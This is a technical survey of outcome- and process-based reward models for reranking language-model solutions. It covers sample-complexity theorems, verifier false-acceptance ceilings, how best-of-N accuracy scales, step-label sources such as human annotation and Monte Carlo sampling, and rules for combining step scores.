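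Suppose a task has 20 decisions with two options each. The past attempts chose at random, and the new policy always takes one particular option. At each decision, the new policy takes that option twice as often as the past attempts did, so the coverage $C$ is 2. But it produces its full sequence of choices about a million times as often. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller ratio is enough for learning from outcome feedback. Researchers had assumed that such learning depends on the larger one, because each label covers a whole sequence.

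The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards and that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function. Coverage is the harder condition to meet with language models, because the situation before each step is the entire text so far, which few solutions share. The step-level ratio can then be as large as the ratio for whole sequences, unless the analysis groups texts that express the same reasoning.

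Guo's ratio, if correct, would not contradict this theorem, because $n/\ln n$ is smaller than $n$ for long solutions and so is within a polynomial factor. Guo makes the same point and adds that the two results concern different tasks, since one learner produces a verifier and the other a policy. A polynomial factor can still matter in practice, for example if a lab needs 21.7 times as many labels.

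Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how many extra attempts learning from outcomes requires. When each of $H$ steps has a reward between 0 and 1 and the goal is to maximise their sum, learning from outcomes takes on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, while the lower bound for step rewards is $H^3/\epsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ appears even when there are only two actions per step and each action leads to a fixed next state, so Ren and Xie attribute it to merging $H$ rewards into a single number.

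### When outcome feedback fails

One mistake can make a whole mathematical solution wrong, so a solution is not much like a sum. Ren and Xie also study tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds. They prove that an offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps, even when $C$ is at most 2. Under their bound, the learner needs at least 262,144 attempts for 20 steps and 268 million for 30 to come within 1/8 of the best success rate.

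Learning from one label per solution is like trying to open a combination lock with 20 two-position dials. A random guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, and every failure looks the same. Feedback on each dial would reveal the whole combination after one attempt.

However, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected stop at the first mistake. With such labels, half of the random attempts would reveal only the first dial, and just one in 524,288 would test the last. If the learner could choose its next attempt, these labels would help greatly, because it could solve the dials one by one. With a fixed set of random attempts, the last dials would remain almost as hard to learn as with outcome labels. The theorem's exponential gap, which applies to feedback on every step, therefore does not automatically extend to first-mistake labels.

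Rewriting success as a sum does not avoid the problem. Subtracting a point at the first wrong dial, for example, requires the description of each situation to include whether all earlier dials are right. Random attempts rarely reach the last dial with all earlier dials right, so the coverage ratio rises from 2 to about a million. The lock is hard because success is so rare in the data, far rarer than for a generator that solves a problem 10 percent of the time.

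Exponential gaps can also arise in short solutions. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses its own attempts. When a limited set of data can cover all the policies under consideration, outcome feedback multiplies the number of attempts needed by a factor of about $H$. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the reward depends on $d$ numerical features. With step rewards, about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ attempts are enough. With only the total reward, the number grows exponentially in $d$, because adding the two rewards hides the simple structure that each has on its own.

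Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a pessimistic conclusion by another route. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, because good beginnings can go wrong and bad ones can recover. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each step, then judging step $t$ from outcomes with total error at most $\epsilon$ takes at least

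$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

outcomes when the remaining signal is weak. Here $\Delta^2$ measures the difference immediately after the step. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a million outcomes can be enough only for steps within about 110 steps of the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit is about 32. Emadi places this setting outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length.

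### What carries over to a reranker

These limits apply more directly to training a generator than to training a reranker. A generator may have to learn a sequence of steps that is absent from its training data, while a reranker only chooses among solutions already written. If the generator opens the 20-dial lock once in a million attempts, Pass@100 is about 0.01 percent, and even a perfect reranker would almost always fail. Reranking can help only when correct solutions are common enough to appear among the candidates, and if the training problems are similar, correct solutions should also appear in the training data.

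Coverage is also easier to guarantee, because researchers often train an ORM on samples from the same generator whose solutions it will later rerank. Best-of-N can return a solution only if it is among the N samples, so it returns any solution at most N times as often as the generator produces it. With 100 candidates, the coverage ratio for whole solutions is at most 100, no matter how many steps they have. This guarantee no longer holds if the ORM ranks solutions from a different generator or solutions to much harder problems.

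How much data is needed also depends on what the model must get right. Ren and Xie define a coefficient $\kappa$, the largest possible ratio of the squared error in the step rewards to the squared error in the predicted outcomes. When $\kappa$ is large, a model can predict outcomes well and still be badly wrong about individual steps, which can ruin a policy that relies on the step rewards. A reranker uses only the predicted outcomes, so it can tolerate such errors as long as new solutions resemble the training data.

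Emadi's limit has a similar gap when applied to reranking. It concerns a test that judges one early step from a list of successes and failures, without reading the solutions. An ORM reads each solution to the end and can learn from its wording. If an early mistake no longer affects the final answer, the ORM can ignore it and still choose correctly, since choices are usually judged by the final answer. The limit matters more for scoring unfinished solutions in search.

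Credit assignment could still be why PRMs did better on MATH. Outcome labels may be sufficient in principle but still require several times as much data or a better training method. Jia and colleagues suspect the method, writing that any observed gap "likely stems from algorithmic limitations". The theorems do undermine the stronger claim that one label per solution inherently cannot produce a good reranker. Experiments are needed to measure how much sparse labels hurt reranking at realistic amounts of data.

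## How picking the top score turns scoring errors into wrong answers

Every scoring model makes some mistakes, whatever labels it learned from, and reranking does not average them out. If one wrong solution out of 100 gets the highest score, reranking selects a wrong answer, even if the model scored the other 99 well.

### A verifier that only accepts or rejects

The simplest case is a verifier that accepts or rejects each solution instead of scoring it. Suppose 10 percent of a generator's solutions to a problem are correct. The verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct solutions and 10 percent of the wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted solutions at random. Out of 1,000 solutions, the verifier accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Only half of the accepted solutions are correct, and sampling more solutions does not change that share.

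Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that are correct, $\tau$ the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The chance of success with N samples is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p),$$

where $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a random solution. The part in large brackets is the chance that it accepts at least one of the N, which approaches 1. The fraction in front is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and it sets the ceiling.

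| Samples | Pass@N | Success with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% |
| 16 | 81% | 48% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

With four samples, the system does nearly as well as it would with a perfect verifier, but with 64 it fails half the time, even though at least one of the 64 solutions is almost always correct.

The ceiling is easier to work with as odds. The odds that an accepted solution is correct are

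$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\tau}{f},$$

which here is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Accepting every correct solution would raise the ceiling only from 50 to 53 percent, while halving the false acceptances would raise it to 67 percent. On a harder problem, where 1 percent of solutions are correct, the same verifier has a ceiling of 8 percent. False acceptances therefore have to be rare compared with correct solutions, not just rare. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same dependence in a related task, using a verifier to direct attempts toward the problems a model is likely to solve. A false acceptance rate of 5 percent wiped out nearly all of the gain. Most of the learned reward models that Bae tested on hard problems barely separated correct answers from wrong ones.

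*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the limit on accuracy from repeated sampling of computer programs. It used the ordinary unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test sets as the truth. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger ones, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong programs were penalized, for example for hidden bugs, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for extra attempts. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the tests for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

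Checking each candidate several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote accepts such answers more often than a single judge does. Voting lowers the highest accuracy that selection can reach whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. That happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

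### From verdicts to scores

A system that uses scores can be stricter by raising the threshold for accepting a solution. In the example above, a higher threshold might accept only 45 percent of the correct solutions but just 1 percent of the wrong ones, which would raise the ceiling to 83 percent.

Best-of-N raises the threshold automatically as N grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write its accuracy as

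$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Here $u$ is a candidate's position among all possible scores for the problem, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and $Q(u)$ is the share of candidates at that position that are correct. As $N$ grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ shifts toward the highest scores. With 64 candidates, half the time the winner's score is in roughly the top 1 percent.

Gui and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as $N$ grows only if $Q$ turns downward somewhere, so that extremely high scores are less trustworthy than fairly high ones. As Iyengar also shows, with unlimited samples, accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions at the top of the score range. This limit can be higher or lower than the fixed ceiling in the accept-or-reject case.

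### The best correct candidate against the best wrong one

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. The system succeeds only if the correct candidate scores higher.

Suppose that the scores of correct solutions follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that the scores of wrong solutions follow another with mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ draws from a Gaussian is roughly

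$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

A higher mean raises the top score by the same amount however many draws there are, but a wider spread raises it more as the number of draws, N, grows. The means therefore matter most when N is small, and the spreads decide the result when N is large.

For the step from one sample to two, the result is exact:

$$S_2 - S_1 = p(1-p)(2A-1),$$

where $A$ is the pairwise accuracy, the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. The second sample helps if $A$ is above one half, which for Gaussian scores means that $\mu_c$ is above $\mu_w$. Combining the two ends gives four patterns:

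| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| correct solutions | correct solutions, or equal | rises toward 100% |
| correct solutions | wrong solutions | rises, then falls toward 0 |
| wrong solutions | correct solutions | falls, then rises toward 100% |
| wrong solutions | wrong solutions, or equal | falls toward 0 |

Yano and colleagues call the rise followed by a fall "reward hacking", a term for getting a high score without doing the task well. To estimate where the wrong candidates catch up, they set the two highest scores equal:

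$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n},$$

which gives

$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

If the spreads differ by 0.3 and the means by 1, $n^*$ is about 259. If the means differ by 0.5 instead, $n^*$ is about 4. The estimate is this sensitive to the gap between the means because the formula squares the gap and puts it in an exponent.

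Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as a rough scale for when the wrong candidates catch up, not as the best number of samples. A direct calculation shows how rough that scale can be. The table assumes that half of the solutions are correct and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Samples | Equal spreads, means differ by 1 | Wrong spread 1.3, means differ by 1 | Wrong spread 1.3, means differ by 0.5 |
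|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% | 56% |
| 4 | 73% | 68% | 57% |
| 16 | 86% | 71% | 53% |
| 256 | 95% | 64% | 35% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 49% | 16% |

In the middle case, accuracy peaks near 16 samples, well before the $n^*$ of 259, and drops below one half only near 4,000. It peaks where a higher score stops being good evidence that a solution is correct. If wrong solutions have a mean score of 0, about 73 percent of solutions that score near 2.5 are correct, but only about 42 percent of those that score near 5. Scores of wrong solutions are more spread out, so a score as unusual as 5 more likely belongs to a wrong solution.

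Even in the favourable case, where the spreads are equal, drawing more samples reduces errors slowly. At 16 samples, the system still picks a wrong answer 14 percent of the time, although the chance that all 16 are wrong is one in 65,536. Yano and colleagues show that the error of an imperfect Gaussian scorer shrinks only roughly as a power of the number of samples, whereas the chance of having no correct candidate shrinks exponentially.

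Gui and colleagues analyse a score equal to the candidate's true quality plus a random error with the same distribution for every candidate. If the error is Gaussian, more samples always help. With a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat fatter tails, the gains level off. If huge errors are more common still, selection becomes no better than a random pick as samples increase, because nearly every extreme score comes from a huge error and depends little on quality. When the errors are largest for the worst candidates, selection can become worse than random, even with Gaussian errors.

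### Tests on real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues looked for these patterns in real scores. They used six reward models to score a public collection of solutions in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The reward models were general-purpose models from the top of a public ranking, not ORMs trained on the same kinds of problem.

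They report that correct solutions had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of reward model, generator and mathematics benchmark, and that wrong solutions had the larger variance in 16. Problem by problem, about 71 percent of cases had both a higher mean for correct solutions and a larger variance for wrong ones, which are the conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall.

Overall accuracy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B still rose from 33.5 percent at 32 samples to 39.5 percent at 8,192, and three other reward models also improved over that range. In the cases that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, accuracy with the Skywork model fell from 15.7 to 4.9 percent. They define these cases by the decline, so the figure shows how severe the decline can be but not how common it is.

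One reason for the difference is that the turning point may lie far beyond any practical N. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to MATH problems, this reward model's scores averaged 8.3 for correct solutions and 4.7 for wrong ones, with standard deviations of about 2.7 and 3.5. Putting these averages into the formula gives an $n^*$ of roughly 25,000, although individual problems vary widely.

The Gaussian assumption also has limits. Variance measures spread in both directions, but only unusually high scores can get a solution picked. Most of the distributions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct have a longer tail on the low side, so part of the extra variance among wrong solutions comes from very low scores, which don't cause wrong picks. Gaussian curves also fit the scores imperfectly. On MATH problems solved by the older model Pythia-12B, one Skywork model's scores for correct solutions passed a standard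 test of fit on 45 percent of problems, and its scores for wrong solutions passed on 23 percent.

Yano and colleagues also tested a method that stops sampling early. It fits two bell curves to the scores without knowing which solutions are correct, and stops when the lower curve is so wide that a solution from it could get the top score. With one of the reward models, this raised accuracy at the largest budget from 34.3 to 35.0 percent and used 32 percent fewer samples. With the other models, accuracy over all problems barely changed.

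Gui and colleagues found few declines at smaller N. They tested 13 reward models on five benchmarks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In only six of the 65 combinations were the highest-scoring eighth of responses correct less often than average, and all six were on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. Of those six, only Eurus-RM-7B showed a clear rise and then a fall. It did best with two samples and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Starling-RM-7B did worse than random selection from the start and was 16.5 points below it by 32 samples. The wrong programs with the highest scores were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs, and were more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation.

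In a separate test, Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. None showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as N grew when it received the question and answer in the usual format. Declines at large N are possible for any imperfect scorer, and Cobbe and colleagues saw one beyond about 400 samples, but they are not the usual result at the sizes most rerankers use. Accuracy that rises over the tested range may still fall later, because a defect in the top 0.1 percent of scores hardly matters until N is near 1,000.

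### Why good accuracy figures can mislead

The verifier at the start of this section classifies 90 percent of solutions correctly, which is no better than rejecting everything. The ceiling for a problem is above one half only if the verifier is more accurate on that problem than rejecting every solution would be. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) recalls a famous case in which high accuracy was similarly misleading. John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6 percent correct, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time.

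Testing on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions removes this problem, but verifiers with the same accuracy on such a test can still have different ceilings. Suppose one verifier accepts every correct solution and 10 percent of the wrong ones, while a second accepts 90 percent of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones. Both score 95 percent on a balanced test. If 10 percent of a generator's solutions are correct, the first has a ceiling of 53 percent and the second 100 percent.

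A theoretical analysis by Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, leads to the same distinction. They summarise a verifier by Youden's index, $J = \tau - f$, which is 0.9 for both of these. If a system samples until the verifier accepts something, with no limit on how selective it may be, its accuracy falls short of perfect by

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}\,J\right).$$

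The loss depends on the overall acceptance rate $s$ as well as on $J$. The first verifier accepts 19 percent of all solutions and loses 47 points, while the second accepts 9 percent and loses none.

Pairwise accuracy is closer to what a reranker does, since it compares candidates for the same problem, but it counts every pair equally. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are correct, which gives 900 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. If a wrong candidate has the top score and the rest are in the right order, only 10 pairs are out of order, so the reranker chooses a wrong candidate even though pairwise accuracy is 98.9 percent. If one correct candidate has the top score and the other nine have the lowest scores, pairwise accuracy falls to 10 percent, but the reranker still chooses a correct candidate.

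The chance of picking a wrong answer also grows with the number of wrong candidates. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, notes that best-of-N accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy because one ranking error makes the model fail the whole item. If scores are Gaussian with equal spread and the model ranks a correct candidate above a wrong one 90 percent of the time, one correct candidate will outscore nine wrong ones about 61 percent of the time.

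Viola calculates the worst case. With $K$ candidates and pairwise accuracy $A$, the loss from choosing the top score can be as large as

$$(1-A)\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

of the full range of outcomes, up to a maximum of 1. With 32 candidates, even 99 percent pairwise accuracy does not rule out the worst possible choice on every problem.

Statistics that mix problems together can also mislead, because a scorer can appear accurate just by giving high scores to all solutions to easy problems and low scores to all solutions to hard ones. That doesn't help it choose among solutions to the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified's software tasks, Iyengar found that a verifier's ranking accuracy was 0.79 when comparing solutions across tasks but 0.75 within a task.

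These worst cases are rare in practice. Viola tested how well several measures of a reward model's accuracy predicted its success at choosing among 32 answers. Pairwise accuracy within each problem put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.86, against 0.64 for the correlation across all problems. Gui and colleagues found that ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which reward models would benefit from a limit on N about as well as their own measure of the top scores did. The six models that failed on MBPP+ were poor at ranking in general. But in a synthetic test with larger errors on worse candidates, a scorer with a ranking accuracy of 83 percent did best at 32 samples and got worse with more. Pairwise accuracy is a reasonable first check at moderate N, but only a test of best-of-N itself shows how a scorer performs among the top scores.

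### The same weakness in ORMs and PRMs

None of these formulas depends on how the scoring model was trained, so they also apply to PRMs. Once a PRM's step scores are combined, the system still chooses correctly only if the best correct candidate outscores the best wrong one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) applies the arithmetic of false acceptances directly to PRMs and argues that training on pairs of steps reduces false acceptances at any given rate of correct acceptances. The proof assumes that this training widens the gap between the scores of right and wrong steps. That assumption is based on plots of one set of models, so the benefit is an empirical finding and not a general property of PRMs.

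Step labels can improve a scoring model's average accuracy without changing any of its choices. In the dairy problem, the best correct candidate scores 0.72 and the highest-scoring wrong one, candidate 4, scores 0.64. Suppose the model learns from step labels to recognise the more common mistake, leaving out this morning's milk, and the scores of the four candidates with that mistake drop to 0.05. The model is now much better at telling right from wrong, but it still picks the same solution, and candidate 4 is still only 0.08 behind. Lowering candidate 4's score to 0.30 instead would improve average accuracy less but do more to prevent the model from picking a wrong solution.

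Step labels therefore help selection only if they lower the scores of the most convincing wrong solutions relative to the best correct ones. Lightman and colleagues focused on labeling convincing wrong solutions, and part of the benefit they found may come from that focus. An ORM could benefit in the same way if researchers collected outcome labels for the wrong solutions it scores highest.

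## How step-level scores are made and combined into one ranking

A PRM learns from step labels, which can come from people, from another language model that reads each step, or from sampling more solutions. The source of the labels determines what a step score of 0.9 means, so it also affects how a reranker should combine the step scores into one number per candidate.

### Labels from human annotators

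For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked annotators to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and makes progress, while a neutral one is acceptable but does not advance the solution. The annotators saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one could have biased them toward its method. Before the main phase, each annotator labeled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time.

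Annotation stopped at the first negative step, so the PRM trained only on steps that followed correct ones. Its score for a step estimates the chance that the step is correct, given that all earlier steps are correct. Uesato and colleagues marked every step after the first mistake as incorrect, so a score learned from their labels estimates the chance that the solution contains no mistake up to and including that step.

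Wrong steps are scarce in PRM800K, even though most of its solutions fail. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that this imbalance makes PRMs accept too many wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95 percent of the correct steps but also 69 percent of the wrong ones. The paper instead trains a PRM on pairs of steps, one right and one wrong, that continue the same partial solution. PRM800K provided about 26,000 pairs. Treating later steps of a solution as wrong continuations of an earlier point raised the total to about 220,000 without new annotation. The resulting PRM accepted 47 percent of the wrong steps. Many of the added "wrong" steps are true statements that come too early, so the model also learns about the order of steps.

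### Labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with a sampling method called Monte Carlo labeling. To label a step, a language model called the completer continues the solution from that step N times, and a program counts how many continuations, K, reach the right final answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the success rate, K/N. They labeled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using eight continuations per step.

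Both labels depend on $v$, the completer's chance of success from that step. The soft label estimates $v$ directly, while the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-v)^N$:

| Chance of success from the step | 4 continuations | 8 continuations | 16 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

A 10 percent chance of reaching the correct answer from a step can mean that the step is wrong but the completer sometimes repairs the mistake, or that the step is correct but the rest of the problem is hard. If a step is labeled positive when at least one of eight continuations reaches the correct answer, the wrong step gets a positive label 57 percent of the time, and the correct step gets a negative one 43 percent of the time. More continuations reduce the second error but increase the first.

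Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86 percent accurate with four continuations per step and less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations were added, though PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well. Soft labels have their own bias, because a correct step gets less than 1 whenever the completer fails later. They are also noisy. With eight continuations and a true chance of success of 50 percent, the standard deviation is 18 percentage points.

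Label quality also depends on the completer's ability. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not trained on the questions gave much worse ones. Labels may therefore be least reliable on new, hard problems.

Labeling a 10-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 continuations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so if all steps have the same length, the 80 contain about as much text as 36 full solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues expect this to cost far less than human annotation, but the same computation could produce 36 additional full solutions, each with its own outcome label. A comparison that trains a PRM and an ORM on the same number of solutions therefore uses much more computation to label the PRM's data.

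Monte Carlo labels also complicate the argument about sparsity, because they are made only from outcomes. A token-level ORM learns to estimate how often solutions with a given opening succeed, and the soft label estimates the same frequency using a different generator. The ORM's training data usually contains one ending for each long opening, while Monte Carlo labeling supplies eight. If the extra labels improve reranking, the improvement comes from having more outcomes per opening, not from human judgment of the steps.

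### "Can still reach the answer" and "is correct"

A step can be correct even if the generator usually fails after it, as with the opening step 68 + 82 = 150 in the dairy problem. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes PRMs, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict future success. A model trained on Monte Carlo labels is closer to a value model, though researchers usually call it a PRM.

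Researchers labeled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, by Monte Carlo sampling and by having a 72-billion-parameter language model judge each step. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on each set of labels, and a third on the human labels in PRM800K. One test measured how well each PRM found the first mistake in a solution, or recognized that there was none. The other measured final-answer accuracy when the PRM chose among eight candidate solutions.

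| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first mistake (F1 score) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the three in opposite orders, but the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and a majority vote did slightly better than all three, at 66.2 percent. Other differences also affect the comparison with human labels, because PRM800K contains fewer solutions and they come from a different generator.

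Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. Best-of-8 counts these as successes, so a PRM that correctly rejects them may lose accuracy. A PRM trained on human labels located the mistake in 38 percent of such solutions, compared with 4 percent for one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. Training a PRM to predict whether each step is correct is better for checking reasoning, but when reranking is judged by final answers, predicting whether a step can still lead to the right answer is closer to what is measured.

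The two automatic methods can also be used to check each other. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the mistake was, which left about 40 percent of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Hard labels worked much better than soft ones after this filtering, though the difference had been small before.

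### Scoring the progress a step makes

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, score the change in the chance of success instead of the chance itself. If $v_t$ is the chance after step $t$, the progress made by that step is

$$a_t = v_t - v_{t-1}.$$

If the step that adds this morning's milk in the dairy problem raises the chance of reaching the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.90, that step scores 0.60. A later step that leaves the chance at 0.90 scores zero, even if it is correct.

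Considering progress as well as the chance of success is useful in search, where the system must choose which unfinished solutions to extend. Setlur and colleagues give an example with two of them, one with a 0.60 chance of success and the other with 0.30. Possible next steps take the first to 0.70 or 0.55 and the second to 0.50. A search that keeps the two highest chances keeps 0.70 and 0.55, even though the step to 0.55 made the first solution worse, and drops the step that raised the second from 0.30 to 0.50. Considering progress as well makes the search more likely to keep that step.

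Progress is the change in a separate model's chance of finishing the solution correctly from before a step to after it. This model is called the prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, even after a bad step, and a very weak one nearly always fails, so in both cases the chance of success changes little. A useful prover is between these extremes and may even be weaker than the generator. The search score is $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the generator's chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the progress under the prover and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

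Progress scores add little to the reranking of finished solutions. Summed over a solution of $T$ steps, they give

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-v_{t-1}) = v_T-v_0.$$

The starting chance $v_0$ is the same for every candidate for a problem, so the sum ranks candidates exactly as the last score does. Setlur and colleagues report that their method is more than 8 percent more accurate than an ORM for the same computation at test time, but they compared beam search using progress scores with best-of-N using an ORM. Both the selection procedure and the scoring model differed, so the result does not show that progress scores rerank better.

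### Three candidates, several rules

Suppose a PRM scores three candidates. Candidate A has five steps, each scored 0.95. Candidate B also has five steps, with four scored 0.99 and a middle one scored 0.60. Candidate C has twenty steps, each scored 0.98.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.774 | 0.576 | 0.668 | A |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.98 | C |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.912 | 0.98 | C |
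| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | B |

Each candidate wins under at least one rule, although the step scores never change. The right choice depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{all steps correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{earlier steps correct}).$$

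This is why Lightman and colleagues used the product. Labels that stop at the first mistake teach the PRM roughly these conditional probabilities.

The product is poorly suited to Monte Carlo scores, because each score already takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose a correct solution to the dairy problem opens with 68 + 82 = 150, adds this morning's milk and reaches $616, with step scores of 0.30, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. A wrong solution includes all the milk but does not account for the unsold gallons, and its step scores are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.40. The product is 0.24 for the correct solution and 0.31 for the wrong one, and the minimum also favors the wrong one. Both rules penalize the correct solution for a mistake that the generator often makes after that opening but did not make here. Using only the last score, 0.95 for the correct solution and 0.40 for the wrong one, ranks them in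 the right order.

The product also penalizes length. If every step scores 0.98, a solution with up to 12 steps has a higher product than candidate A, and a longer one has a lower product. This penalty is justified if 0.98 is each step's chance of being correct, because a 20-step solution then has a 33 percent chance of containing a mistake. But a PRM may also give 0.98 to a trivial restatement that is almost certainly correct, and the product then penalizes a solution just for being divided into more steps.

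The geometric mean, which is the product raised to the power $1/T$, removes this penalty but, like the mean, can be raised by padding a solution with high-scoring steps. If candidate B gained ten more steps at 0.99, its mean would rise to 0.964 and its geometric mean to 0.957, both above A's 0.95, even though B would still contain the doubtful step. Such padding doesn't change the minimum. The minimum can still penalize length, because a longer solution gives the PRM more chances to score a good step too low.

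Repetition is one form of padding seen in practice. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) used the Math-Shepherd PRM to rank nine language models by the quality of their reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning came first because each of its repeated steps was valid on its own, but it came eighth under a rubric that penalized repetition.

### How much the rule matters in practice

Experiments support matching the rule to the labels. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked much better than the product or the minimum for several PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also found the last score weak with human labels and much better with Math-Shepherd's labels. Lightman and colleagues, who used human labels, found little difference between the product and the minimum. Choosing among 1,860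 solutions per problem, their PRM reached 78.2 percent with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum, a difference of three problems out of 500. When neutral steps were counted as negative, the product gave 77.4 percent and the minimum 77.8 percent.

Two rules for combining step scores can choose different solutions and still have nearly the same accuracy. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product and the geometric mean on fixed sets of 32 solutions per problem, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. On MATH-500, the product chose a correct answer for 372 problems and the geometric mean for 369. The rules chose different solutions for 216 problems, but only 13 of those pairs had one right answer and one wrong answer.

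Zheng then deleted a step from one solution, added the shortened copy to the pool in place of another candidate and scored it again. Deleting a step can raise the product because it removes a number below 1. Candidate A, for example, would go from 0.774 to 0.815 if its other scores stayed the same. The deletion changed the product's choice 9.6 percentage points more often than the geometric mean's, averaged over seven scoring models and two benchmarks. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was only one or two points in the more controlled comparison, and not statistically clear. A changed choice isn't necessarily wrong, so the test measures stability more than accuracy.

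No single rule works best across other tasks. In a test with images and text, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found that the geometric mean was best or close to best among five rules. For biological reasoning, *DC-W2S* (2026) reports that the average and the last step generally ranked candidates most reliably. In *ToolComp* (2025), where models answer questions by calling software tools, the maximum worked best. It would be a strange choice for a proof, because one good step could earn a high score for a proof with mistakes everywhere else.

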